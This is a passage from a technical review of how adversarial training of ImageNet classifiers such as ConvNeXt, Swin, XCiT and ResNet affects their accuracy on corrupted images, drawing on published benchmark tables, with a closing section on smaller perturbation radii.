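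ARES-Bench has scores only for the finished XCiTs, so there is no direct test of how much the light recipe lowers their corruption accuracy. Robust models trained with heavier augmentation score higher at similar clean accuracy, but they also differ in architecture. The robust ResNet-50s suggest that the recipe matters little, since three different recipes gave them almost the same corruption score.

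Liu and colleagues found that heavier augmentation can also raise robust accuracy. They tested this on a Swin-S, again adding one change at a time:

| Recipe (each row adds to the one above) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None of the changes | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| Mixup | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| Softened labels | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| Running average of the weights | 76.6% | 55.6% |

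Mixup accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points. Each of the other steps adds a point or less, which is within the sampling error of a test on 1,000 images. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain from augmentation to reduced overfitting. They also found that a weight decay of 0.1 lowered robust accuracy from 55.4% to 53.7%, although Debenedetti and colleagues had gotten their best results with 0.5.

This comparison includes three attacks but not ImageNet-C. Only the finished Swin-S has a corruption score, 37.1. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher than that of the version with none of the changes, so its corruption accuracy is probably higher too, but there is no way to tell how much of that increase is due to Mixup.

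### Starting from a standard model

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) resolved part of the disagreement about augmentation. Heavy augmentation made adversarial training of a ConvNeXt fail when it started from random weights. Debenedetti and colleagues had seen the same failure with ConvNeXt-T, which reached only 0.08% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. When Singh and colleagues instead started from a ConvNeXt-T that already had standard training on ImageNet-1K, heavy augmentation worked from the first epoch.

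The table shows their results for ConvNeXt-T. They trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, so the ℓ2 and ℓ1 columns give accuracy under attacks not used in training.

| Recipe (each row adds to the one above) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| Standardly trained start | 69.4% | 41.6% | 42.4% | 18.9% |
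| Heavy augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |

More computation during adversarial training is not the main reason for these gains. A rough measure of its cost is the number of times each image passes through the network. Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T needed 220 passes to reach 44.4% robust accuracy, while Singh and colleagues' version with heavy augmentation and 50 epochs reached 46.5% with 150. (This leaves out the cost of the standard training, but such models are free to download.)

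In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for why it helps to start from weights produced by standard training. They adversarially trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10. From random weights, it reached only about 30% accuracy under attack even on its own training images, so the problem was underfitting. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet raised its robust accuracy by about 20 points. Singh and colleagues' models use ImageNet-1K for both standard and adversarial training, so the standard stage adds no new images and only makes a hard optimization problem easier.

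The full recipe raises ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy by 8.4 points. In ARES-Bench, robust models with higher clean accuracy mostly have higher corruption scores, so I expect the recipe to have some effect on corruption accuracy.

Singh and colleagues report no ImageNet-C results for any of these steps, so the size of the effect is unknown. They have published their models, so measuring it would require no new training.

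### Unseen attacks and corruptions

Accuracy under unseen attacks might seem a reasonable substitute for a corruption score, since corruptions are also absent from a robust model's training. For these attacks, Singh and colleagues used an ℓ2 radius of 2 and an ℓ1 radius of 75, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 attack could switch four values from one extreme to the other, and the ℓ1 attack could switch 75.

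Heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by 4.9 points under the ℓ∞ attack used in training, but lowered it by 4.3 points under the ℓ2 attack and 4.0 points under the ℓ1 attack. A recipe can therefore make a model more resistant to the training attack but less resistant to other changes.

A small change to the architecture prevented this loss. ConvNeXt-T normally begins by cutting the image into separate patches of 4×4 pixels. Singh and colleagues replaced this first stage with a convolutional stem, two layers of small overlapping filters that each halve the resolution. It adds only 0.1% to the parameter count. After the full recipe, the model with the new stem has these advantages over the one without:

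| Architecture | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | +0.3 | +0.9 | +10.4 | +9.6 |
| ViT-S | +3.3 | +4.1 | +12.9 | +11.6 |

Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps so much against unseen attacks. It might also help on corrupted images, since Tian and colleagues traced part of Swin's weakness on them to its non-overlapping patches, though they found this in standard models. If the stem improves both the standard and the adversarially trained model, the gap between them might not shrink.

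Some evidence on whether unseen attacks can stand in for corruptions comes from models that appear in both studies. Singh and colleagues attacked six robust models from other groups that also have ImageNet-C scores in ARES-Bench:

| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | 1 − mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 38.1% | 22.1% | 4.5% | 19.5 |
| XCiT-S, Debenedetti and colleagues | 41.8% | 46.2% | 22.7% | 28.5 |
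| XCiT-M, Debenedetti and colleagues | 45.2% | 48.2% | 22.7% | 30.2 |
| XCiT-L, Debenedetti and colleagues | 47.6% | 49.4% | 23.7% | 32.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, Liu and colleagues | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% | 38.8 |
| Swin-B, Liu and colleagues | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% | 39.3 |

The Wide-ResNet is worst on every measure. Among the five newer models, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack predicts corruption accuracy poorly. XCiT-L has the highest ℓ2 accuracy and ConvNeXt-B the lowest, yet ConvNeXt-B scores 6.8 points higher than XCiT-L on ImageNet-C. The ten-point gains from the convolutional stem are therefore weak evidence for a similar gain on corrupted images.

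The six models rank in the same order on ℓ∞ robustness and ImageNet-C. But clean accuracy rises in nearly the same order, and the adversarially trained ViT-B has a clearly better corruption score than XCiT-L despite about the same ℓ∞ robustness.

Singh and colleagues also found that their models do better, without further training, on images larger than the 224 pixels used in training. At 256 pixels, the ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem gains 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. Testing at a larger size is questionable on ImageNet-C, because enlarging the already corrupted images alters the corruptions, as happened with RobustBench's old preprocessing error.

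### ImageNet-21K and the standard models

More pretraining data has a large and well-measured effect on standard models. Liu and colleagues scored eight models with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, and a Swin-L only with that pretraining. The table leaves out ViT-L, one of the eight, because they did not train it adversarially. The last two columns give the gap in corruption accuracy between each adversarially trained model and its two possible standard counterparts.

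| Model | Standard, ImageNet-1K only | Standard, ImageNet-21K | Adversarially trained | Gap to 1K peer | Gap to 21K peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.5 | 56.3 | 36.5 | 14.0 | 19.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 53.2 | 59.6 | 38.8 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 55.4 | 63.7 | 40.7 | 14.7 | 23.0 |
| Swin-S | 45.1 | 50.6 | 37.1 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| Swin-B | 45.6 | 56.4 | 39.3 | 6.3 | 17.1 |
| Swin-L | – | 61.3 | 43.4 | – | 17.9 |
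| ViT-S | 32.0 | 47.1 | 27.8 | 4.2 | 19.3 |
| ViT-B | 34.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 | −2.3 | 20.9 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raises the corruption score of every standard model in the table, by 5.5 to 23.2 points. Better clean accuracy cannot fully explain these gains, because the two standard Swin-S models differ by only 0.1 points on clean images (83.2% and 83.3%) but by 5.5 points on corrupted ones.

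ViT-B's gain from ImageNet-21K is large mostly because its ImageNet-1K version is weak. Measured from DeiT-B's 51.5 instead, the gain is about 6 points, close to ConvNeXt-B's 6.4.

The gap to the stronger peers is large for every architecture and grows with model size in all three families. For Swin, this reverses the earlier trend. From Swin-S to Swin-B, the adversarially trained model gains 2.2 points, while the pretrained standard model gains 5.8.

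The gap between robust and standard models can widen even while robust models improve quickly. The corruption score of Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained models rises by 25.4 points from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-L, from 15.3 to 40.7. Over the same step, the score of the best standard peer in ARES-Bench rises by 37.6 points, from 26.1 for a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels to 63.7. The gap therefore grows from 10.8 to 23.0 points.

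The appropriate peer depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model to deploy can download the ImageNet-21K version, so the larger gap is the corruption accuracy they would lose by choosing a robust model instead. Isolating the effect of adversarial training requires models trained on the same data, and most of Liu and colleagues' robust models were trained only on ImageNet-1K.

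### Pretrained weights as a starting point

The obvious remedy is to give the adversarially trained model the same pretraining. Liu and colleagues tried this by starting adversarial training from weights pretrained in three ways: on ImageNet-21K; with SimMIM, which trains a model to fill in hidden parts of images; and with CLIP, which trains a model to match images with their captions.

| Model | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
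|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| | ImageNet-21K | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| | SimMIM | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| | CLIP | 69.0% | 42.8% |

Starting Swin-B from ImageNet-21K weights instead of random ones made training faster but hardly changed the final robust accuracy after 100 epochs. Starting from CLIP weights lowered robust accuracy by 6.9 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's image network depends on the text network it was trained with, and that adversarial training has to rebuild the image network once the two are separated.

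Other groups also found no benefit from the larger dataset. Singh and colleagues compared ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K starting weights in three settings, and robust accuracy changed by −0.4 to +0.2 points. Mo and colleagues found that ImageNet-21K gave slightly lower robust accuracy than ImageNet-1K on CIFAR-10 and no advantage on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

These comparisons all measure accuracy under attack. ImageNet-21K pretraining improves corruption accuracy in standard models, and it could do the same in adversarially trained ones even if it doesn't improve their robust accuracy. The training curves give some reason to doubt this, though. When Liu and colleagues started from ImageNet-21K weights, clean accuracy fell and then only partly recovered, which they describe as catastrophic forgetting. If the network loses part of what it learned about clean images, it may also lose what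 made it accurate on corrupted ones.

The Swin-L pair may be the best available test. The adversarially trained model scores 17.9 points lower than its counterpart (43.4 against 61.3). Liu and colleagues consider weights pretrained on a larger dataset a better start for adversarial training than random ones, because they speed it up. If their Swin-L started from such weights, both models had the same pretraining, and the extra data did not prevent a large loss.

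### How standard models improve with data and size

Zimmerli and colleagues measured how the losses of 36 standard models depend on the amount of training data and the number of parameters. They measure loss by the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the image is changed. They use this name even for changes, such as fog, that do not target the model. For ImageNet-C they approximate the rate by the share of clean accuracy lost, the measure used earlier for the ARES-Bench pairs. For example, a model with 80% clean accuracy and 60% corrupted accuracy has a loss of 25%. This approximation is slightly too low because, by chance, a model classifies some images correctly only after the change. On 19 other kinds of change, where Zimmerli and colleagues could compute both the rate and the approximation, the difference averaged 3.1 points.

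Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training images is associated with a 3.2-point lower loss, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4-point lower loss. These figures are averages over six types of change, one of which is ImageNet-C. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data fell to 0.5 points per tenfold increase, while the effect of size stayed at 12.5. Going from a million images to a billion would therefore lower the loss by about 9.6 points by the first estimate, but by only about 1.5 by the second.

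Comparing pairs of similar models shows performance on ImageNet-C more directly. The losses below are averages over the five severities. Zimmerli and colleagues used 19 corruptions instead of the usual 15.

| Model | What changes | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2-B | Adds ImageNet-21K | 19.6% | 16.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million to 2 billion images (LAION) | 38.4% | 37.5% |
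| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million to 2.5 billion images (MetaCLIP) | 28.9% | 24.9% |
| ViT with 32-pixel patches | 88 to 307 million parameters | 26.9% | 23.5% |
| CLIP trained on DFN-2B | 150 to 428 million parameters | 33.3% | 22.0% |

More data helps in each of the first three pairs, but by very different amounts. The choice of images also matters. A CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B's 2 billion filtered images loses 22.0%, less than the one trained on MetaCLIP's 2.5 billion.

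These figures show only how standard peers improve. In the ARES-Bench estimates, the adversarially trained Swin-B and its standard ImageNet-1K peer both have accuracy losses of about 32% under corruption, compared with about 23% for the standard Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. For Swin-L, the estimated loss is 30% for the adversarially trained model and 20% for the pretrained standard one.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

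A network initialized from ImageNet-21K or CLIP weights sees the extra images only during standard training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead computed adversarial examples for the web images themselves. Their method, AdvXL, let them train a ViT-g with a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images. This model reached 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 points above the previous record.

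AdvXL saves computation by splitting training into two stages. The first stage uses images shrunk to 112×112 pixels and a one-step attack. A much shorter second stage uses full-size images and a three-step attack. In a trial with ViT-B on ImageNet-1K, shrinking the images cut computation by 75%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by 2.0 points. Without the second stage, accuracy under that attack fell from 52.5% to 39.3%.

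Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues use a text network from an earlier CLIP-style model to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a matching list for the image, and the attack changes the image to make the two lists match less closely. The text network stays fixed throughout, which keeps the image network paired with the text network it was trained with.

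*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* uses large numbers of generated images for adversarial training, which is another way to get more data. The method reaches 71.54% robust accuracy, about the same as AdvXL. The training loss oscillated and the model overfitted to the adversarial examples, so the method includes steps to limit both problems.

Both headline results are accuracies under AutoAttack. AdvXL's evaluation plan lists clean accuracy, the 20-step PGD attack and AutoAttack under three norms, none of which measures accuracy on corrupted images. The 71% robust accuracy is well above the 62.3% of the Swin-L in ARES-Bench, but results from the earlier models can't be used to reliably predict a corruption score from that lead.

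An ImageNet-C score for the adversarially trained ViT-g would also need to be compared with another model's score, ideally that of a standard ViT-g trained on DataComp-1B with the same text network. If the other model were trained only on ImageNet, the adversarially trained ViT-g's exposure to corrupted web images could hide a loss of corruption accuracy caused by adversarial training.

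## How much of the gap comes from lower clean accuracy

In the ten ARES-Bench pairs of ConvNeXts, Swins, XCiTs and ViTs, the adversarially trained models have 6.6 points less clean accuracy on average than their standard counterparts. A model that misclassifies a clean image will rarely classify a corrupted version correctly, so lower clean accuracy alone should reduce accuracy on corrupted images somewhat. Liu and colleagues observe that ImageNet-C scores closely follow clean accuracy across their models. Lower clean accuracy could therefore account for part or all of the corruption gap.

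### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary models. The first falls from 80% accuracy on ordinary images to 75% on altered ones, and the second from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the altered images, but it also loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate the two effects, they compare each model with an ordinary model of the same clean accuracy:

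$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the clean accuracy of model $f$, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the altered images, and $\beta(x)$ is the expected accuracy on the altered images for a standard model with clean accuracy $x$. The difference $\rho$ is the effective robustness. It is zero for a model that does exactly as well on the altered images as expected from its clean accuracy.

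Taori and colleagues estimate $\beta$ using only standard models, which are trained on ImageNet-1K without any technique meant to improve robustness. They convert both accuracies to logits, $\mathrm{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and fit a straight line. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, while going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.20. Raw accuracies can't follow a sloping straight line indefinitely because they can't exceed 100%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the probit, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution, and reports much more precise linear trends with either transformation than with raw accuracies.

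Taori and colleagues publish clean accuracy and average corruption accuracy for about 80 standard models. A least-squares fit to these gives

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) \approx 1.41\,\mathrm{logit}(x) - 1.85$$

As a check, this line reproduces their three effective robustness values for corruptions to within about 0.1 points. They report 14.2 points for a ResNet-50 and 13.2 for a ResNeXt-101, both trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and 13.3 for a ResNet-50 trained on four of the test corruptions.

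For example, the Robustness library's ResNet-50, adversarially trained at 4/255, has a clean accuracy of 62.4%, which is a logit of 0.51. From this, the line predicts a logit of about −1.14 on corrupted images, or 24.3% accuracy. The model reaches 32.4%, so its effective robustness is about 8 points.

Taori and colleagues pair this measure with relative robustness, $\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, where $f'$ is the model with the intervention and $f$ the same model without it. For adversarial training, this is the corruption gap with its sign reversed. They consider an intervention useful only if both measures are positive. The robust ResNets satisfy only one of the two conditions:

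| Adversarially trained model | Predicted corruption accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 24.3% | +8.1 | −9.2 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.3% | +11.7 | −17.7 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 3 | 19.7% | +12.1 | −9.8 |
| ResNet-152, feature denoising | 27.7% | +10.3 | −9.8 |

By this measure, lower clean accuracy accounts for more than the whole gap. The corruption accuracy predicted from clean accuracy is about 20 points lower for the 4/255 model than for the standard ResNet-50, but the actual corruption accuracy is only 9.2 points lower.

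The 8/255 model has the lowest corruption accuracy in the table but higher effective robustness than the 4/255 model, so maximizing effective robustness can favor a model that is less accurate on corrupted images. Its predicted corruption accuracy is also an extrapolation, because its clean accuracy is 47.9%, below the 56.5% of AlexNet, the least accurate standard model.

Corruption accuracy and effective robustness also move in opposite directions in the ResNet-50s trained for randomized smoothing. At the lowest noise level, adding a PGD step lowers corruption accuracy but raises effective robustness from about 6 to 15 points, because clean accuracy falls much more than corruption accuracy does.

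### Results on video frames and renditions

Taori and colleagues mainly studied natural image changes, where PGD-trained models also have positive effective robustness and mostly negative relative robustness. Two of their test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, consist of groups of neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to people. A model gets credit for a group only if it labels every frame correctly, so the worst frame decides the result, as in a mild adversarial attack.

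| Test set | Effective robustness | Relative robustness, ResNet-50s |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 | −0.7 |

On average, the adversarially trained models keep more of their accuracy across frames than their starting accuracy predicts, but standard ResNet-50s still label more of the worst frames correctly.

ImageNet-R, the set of art and cartoons, is an exception. One feature-denoising model has an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7, meaning it is 5.7 points more accurate than its standard counterpart.

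### Matching models by clean accuracy

ARES-Bench allows a more direct comparison because some of its older standard networks have nearly the same clean accuracy as newer adversarially trained ones. Its corruption scores are 1 − mCE.

| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy | Corruption score | Standard model | Clean accuracy | Corruption score | Lead of the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
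| ConvNeXt-L | 78.1% | 40.7 | ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| XCiT-L | 75.1% | 32.0 | ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 23.3 | 8.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4% | 24.4 | VGG19 | 72.2% | 11.1 | 13.3 |

VGG19 is a convolutional network from 2014 without ResNet's shortcut connections. In all three pairs, the robust model is clearly better on corrupted images, so adversarial training seems to help by this comparison.

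But the result depends heavily on the choice of standard model. The standard ViT-L trained on ImageNet-1K has 75.2% clean accuracy, almost the same as the robust XCiT-L, and scores 35.4. Compared with this model, the XCiT-L is 3.4 points behind instead of 8.7 points ahead. VGG19 is an especially weak baseline, because its corruption accuracy in Taori and colleagues' collection is about 5 points lower than its clean accuracy predicts. Much of the robust ResNet-152's lead may come from that weakness.

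Fitting a line to all 24 standard ImageNet-1K models in ARES-Bench avoids relying on a single comparison model. The fit uses approximate corruption accuracies, converted from corruption scores using AlexNet's average error. The table compares the actual loss of corruption accuracy within each architecture with the loss that the fitted line predicts from the drop in clean accuracy. The last column excludes the three VGG networks because they have the lowest clean accuracy and strongly affect the slope.

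| Architecture | Actual loss (points) | Predicted loss | Predicted loss without VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 18 | 15 |
| ResNet-152 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 12 | 17 | 14 |
| Swin-B | 5 | 18 | 14 |
| XCiT-L | 14 | 20 | 16 |
| ViT-B | −2 | 5 | 4 |

The actual loss is smaller than the predicted loss in every row, with or without the VGGs. But for ConvNeXt-L and XCiT-L, two of the architectures with the largest corruption gaps, the difference between the two shrinks to about 2 points when the VGGs are excluded. For Swin-B, much of the difference comes from the standard model, which does about 4 to 5 points worse on corrupted images than predicted from its clean accuracy.

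A 2-point difference is small compared with the variation among standard models. In Taori and colleagues' collection, a ResNeXt-101 and a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for a different image size both have 79.0% clean accuracy, but their corruption accuracies are 52.1% and 43.3%. The fitted line gives a typical value for a standard model, and an individual model can easily be several points away from it.

### The missing control

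These comparisons all use other architectures to estimate how a standard model would perform at the robust model's clean accuracy. The robust ConvNeXt-L and the standard ResNet-152 differ in design, size, augmentation and training length, as well as in adversarial training. Modern designs and training recipes also raise the corruption accuracy of standard models, so they could account for the ConvNeXt's 10-point lead even if adversarial training had no effect or lowered corruption accuracy.

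ARES-Bench lacks the proper control, which would be a standard ConvNeXt-L held to about 78.1% clean accuracy, for example by training it on fewer images or stopping early. If that model also had a corruption accuracy of about 40.7%, lower clean accuracy would be enough to explain the robust model's loss. A higher score would mean that adversarial training does additional damage. If the score were lower, adversarial training would be protecting against corruption, but by too little to make up for the loss in clean accuracy.

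Two of Taori and colleagues' standard ResNet-50s nearly provide this control for the ResNets. Both are semi-supervised, meaning they learned from labels for only some of the training images and from an extra task that needs no labels. The extra task was predicting how far an image had been rotated for one model, and recognizing altered versions of the same image for the other.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Average corruption accuracy |
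|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised, altered versions | 61.6% | 33.9% |
| Semi-supervised, rotation | 60.9% | 26.4% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.4% |

The adversarially trained model is 1.5 points below one semi-supervised model and 6.0 points above the other. Those two models beat the fitted line's prediction by about 10 and 4 points. At this level of clean accuracy, the line depends largely on AlexNet and other small networks, so it may underestimate what a weakened ResNet-50 can do. If so, part of the 8 points of effective robustness comes from the ResNet-50 design.

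The two models still support the view that clean accuracy matters a great deal. Neither was adversarially trained, yet their corruption accuracy is 7.7 and 15.2 points lower than that of the fully trained standard ResNet-50. The adversarially trained model's is 9.2 points lower. A similar drop in clean accuracy can therefore produce most of that 9.2-point gap, or an even larger one. The two models' losses differ so much because of their different extra tasks, which evidently affect corruption accuracy themselves.

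Taori and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on random subsets of ImageNet, ranging from 1/2 to 1/32 of the images. These models would be a cleaner control because only the amount of data changes. They followed the normal trend on ImageNet-V2, the newly collected replacement for the validation set, but the published table of corruption accuracies does not include them.

Miller and colleagues found more evidence with small images. They varied the training length, the settings and the number of training images (from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10), and also tested the models on a newer set of similar photographs. Weaker training lowered accuracy on both sets, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. The same was true on the foggy version of CIFAR-10, where the line explains 99% of the variation among 790 models.

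If ImageNet follows the same pattern, the corruption accuracy of a ConvNeXt-L trained on less data should be predictable from its clean accuracy, and it would be fair to adjust for clean accuracy. But Miller and colleagues found that the pattern does not hold for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, so for the noise corruptions, a trend across standard models is a poor substitute for the control.

### The link among robust models

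The adjustment also assumes that clean accuracy predicts corruption accuracy for adversarially trained models. Li and colleagues found in OODRobustBench that adversarial training strengthens this link for most corruptions on CIFAR-10. They measured the link with R², the share of the variation in corruption accuracy that a straight-line fit on clean accuracy explains. For Gaussian and shot noise, R² rises from nearly zero among standard models to about 0.8 among robust ones. Li and colleagues suggest that standard models vary widely in how badly corruption affects them, and that adversarial training reduces these differences.

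On ImageNet the change in R² is much smaller. R² is higher among the robust models for nine of the 15 corruptions and lower for six.

| Corruption | R², standard models | R², adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Impulse noise | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Defocus blur | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Glass blur | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Motion blur | 0.87 | 0.89 |
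| Zoom blur | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Fog | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Contrast | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Pixelation | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| JPEG compression | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The link between clean and corruption accuracy is strong in both groups, averaging 0.84 for standard models and 0.85 for robust ones. These averages aren't quite comparable, because Miller and colleagues, who reported the standard figures, first transformed the accuracies to make the trend straighter. That difference matters less for the adjustment than the strength of the link. Among the robust ImageNet models, clean accuracy explains 88% of the variation in accuracy averaged over all corruptions.

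This correlation comes from comparing models that also differ in architecture and size, and it can disappear within a single architecture. The clean accuracies of the three robust ResNet-50s in ARES-Bench span 3.2 points. Based on the trend among standard models, their corruption scores should span about 5 points, but they are almost the same. Of the two robust Wide-ResNets, the one with 1.3 points more clean accuracy has a corruption score 1.0 point lower. These comparisons involve few models and small differences, but they suggest that a training recipe that restores some clean accuracy won't necessarily restore corruption accuracy.

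### Fog and contrast

Average scores also hide corruptions where lower clean accuracy clearly isn't the main cause of the gap. Shafahi and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 has clean accuracy 4 points higher than AlexNet's, but it correctly labels less than a third as many foggy images. Its effective robustness to fog must be negative, even though its average accuracy over all corruptions is well above what its clean accuracy predicts.

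Correlations reported by Taori and colleagues suggest that this pattern is general. Among models with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on neighbouring video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) has a correlation of 0.80 with effective robustness on JPEG-compressed images, but about −0.6 with effective robustness on fog and contrast. Adversarially trained models account for most of the gains on video frames, so they are probably also the ones that do badly in fog and low contrast.

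The overall loss seems to have at least two parts. For most corruptions, the loss is roughly what would be expected from lower clean accuracy, or smaller. The loss is much larger for fog and contrast, which fits the frequency argument better.

### The trade-off and the adjusted view

Liu and colleagues conclude that there is an inherent trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within an architecture. Their same-architecture comparisons show a trade-off in nearly every case. But almost all of their robust models were trained at the same radius, 4/255, so the comparisons show that this kind of training usually reduces natural robustness, not that every version of it must.

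Adjusting for clean accuracy doesn't contradict those comparisons. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so any resulting loss of corruption accuracy is still caused by adversarial training. The adjustment only helps explain how the loss happens.

Only the unadjusted scores matter for choosing a model. A robust ConvNeXt-L may do well for a network with 78.1% clean accuracy, but the standard version is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, so a user who only needs to handle corrupted images can deploy that instead. If the model must also resist attacks, the choice is among robust models, where clean accuracy is a useful first guide to corruption accuracy when no corruption scores are available, though it is less useful for fog and impulse noise.

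The results adjusted for clean accuracy suggest that, for most corruptions, adversarial training mainly makes the network a weaker classifier in general. Without the adjustment, the gap looks like evidence of specific damage to the network's ability to handle corruption. If the loss on most corruptions does come from weaker classification in general, better training could reduce it by recovering clean accuracy. The losses on fog and contrast would probably remain, because they seem to come from the features the network learns to use.

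## Smaller perturbation radii and adversarial examples as data augmentation

The usual radius of 4/255 comes from research on attacks, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be best for corrupted images. A smaller radius lowers clean accuracy less, and mixing clean images into training can prevent the loss altogether. Both changes reduce resistance to attacks somewhat, but with them adversarial examples can improve accuracy on corrupted images, even on the full ImageNet.

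### The best radius on small images

Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii. A ResNet-18 with standard training labels 74.6% of the corrupted images correctly. Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the usual choice for that dataset, lowers this slightly to 73.8%, but training at 1/255 raises it to 82.7%.

Their ℓ2 models show how individual corruptions contribute to the average:

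| ℓ2 radius | Average | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 74.6% | 47.1% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 59.6% | 86.0% | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| 0.05 | 81.9% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 80.8% | 65.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 90.2% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.2 | 82.9% | 85.1% | 89.9% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
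| 1 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

Average accuracy peaks at a radius of 0.1, a fifth of the radius common in research on ℓ2 attacks. Accuracy under noise and compression also rises and then falls as the radius grows. Accuracy under fog and low contrast falls from the smallest radius onwards, so a small radius limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. The best radius differs among the corruptions that benefit, and is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise.

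Kireev and colleagues attribute the peak to the loss of clean accuracy, which grows with the radius and eventually outweighs the benefit on corrupted images.

### The test on ImageNet-100

Kireev and colleagues searched over radii on ImageNet-100, which has every tenth ImageNet class at the normal image size, because a search on the full dataset would have taken too much compute. They again used a ResNet-18. The table gives the best result from each search, along with the result for RLAT, their own variant of adversarial training.

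| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| RLAT | 86.5% | 48.8% |

The gains are 0.2 points for ℓ∞ training and 0.9 for ℓ2 training, compared with more than 8 points for each on CIFAR-10. None of the ℓ∞ radii tried, from 0.01/255 to 4/255, gave a gain of more than 0.2 points. A difference that small could be chance, since repeated RLAT runs on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The experiment is better evidence that a well-chosen radius can close the corruption gap than that it can produce a clear advantage.

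The experiment is also small, with a tenth of the classes and a network much smaller than a ConvNeXt-L. Salman and colleagues' public ResNet-50s cover a range of radii on the full ImageNet, so measuring a similar curve there would need no new training. Gavrikov and Keuper linked low-frequency dependence in adversarially trained models to lower benchmark accuracy, which gives some reason to expect smaller radii to do better.

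Kireev and colleagues also report accuracy by severity, which is relevant to Liu and colleagues' claim that robust models hold up better under severe corruption. The table includes Fast PAT, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another group.

| Training | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
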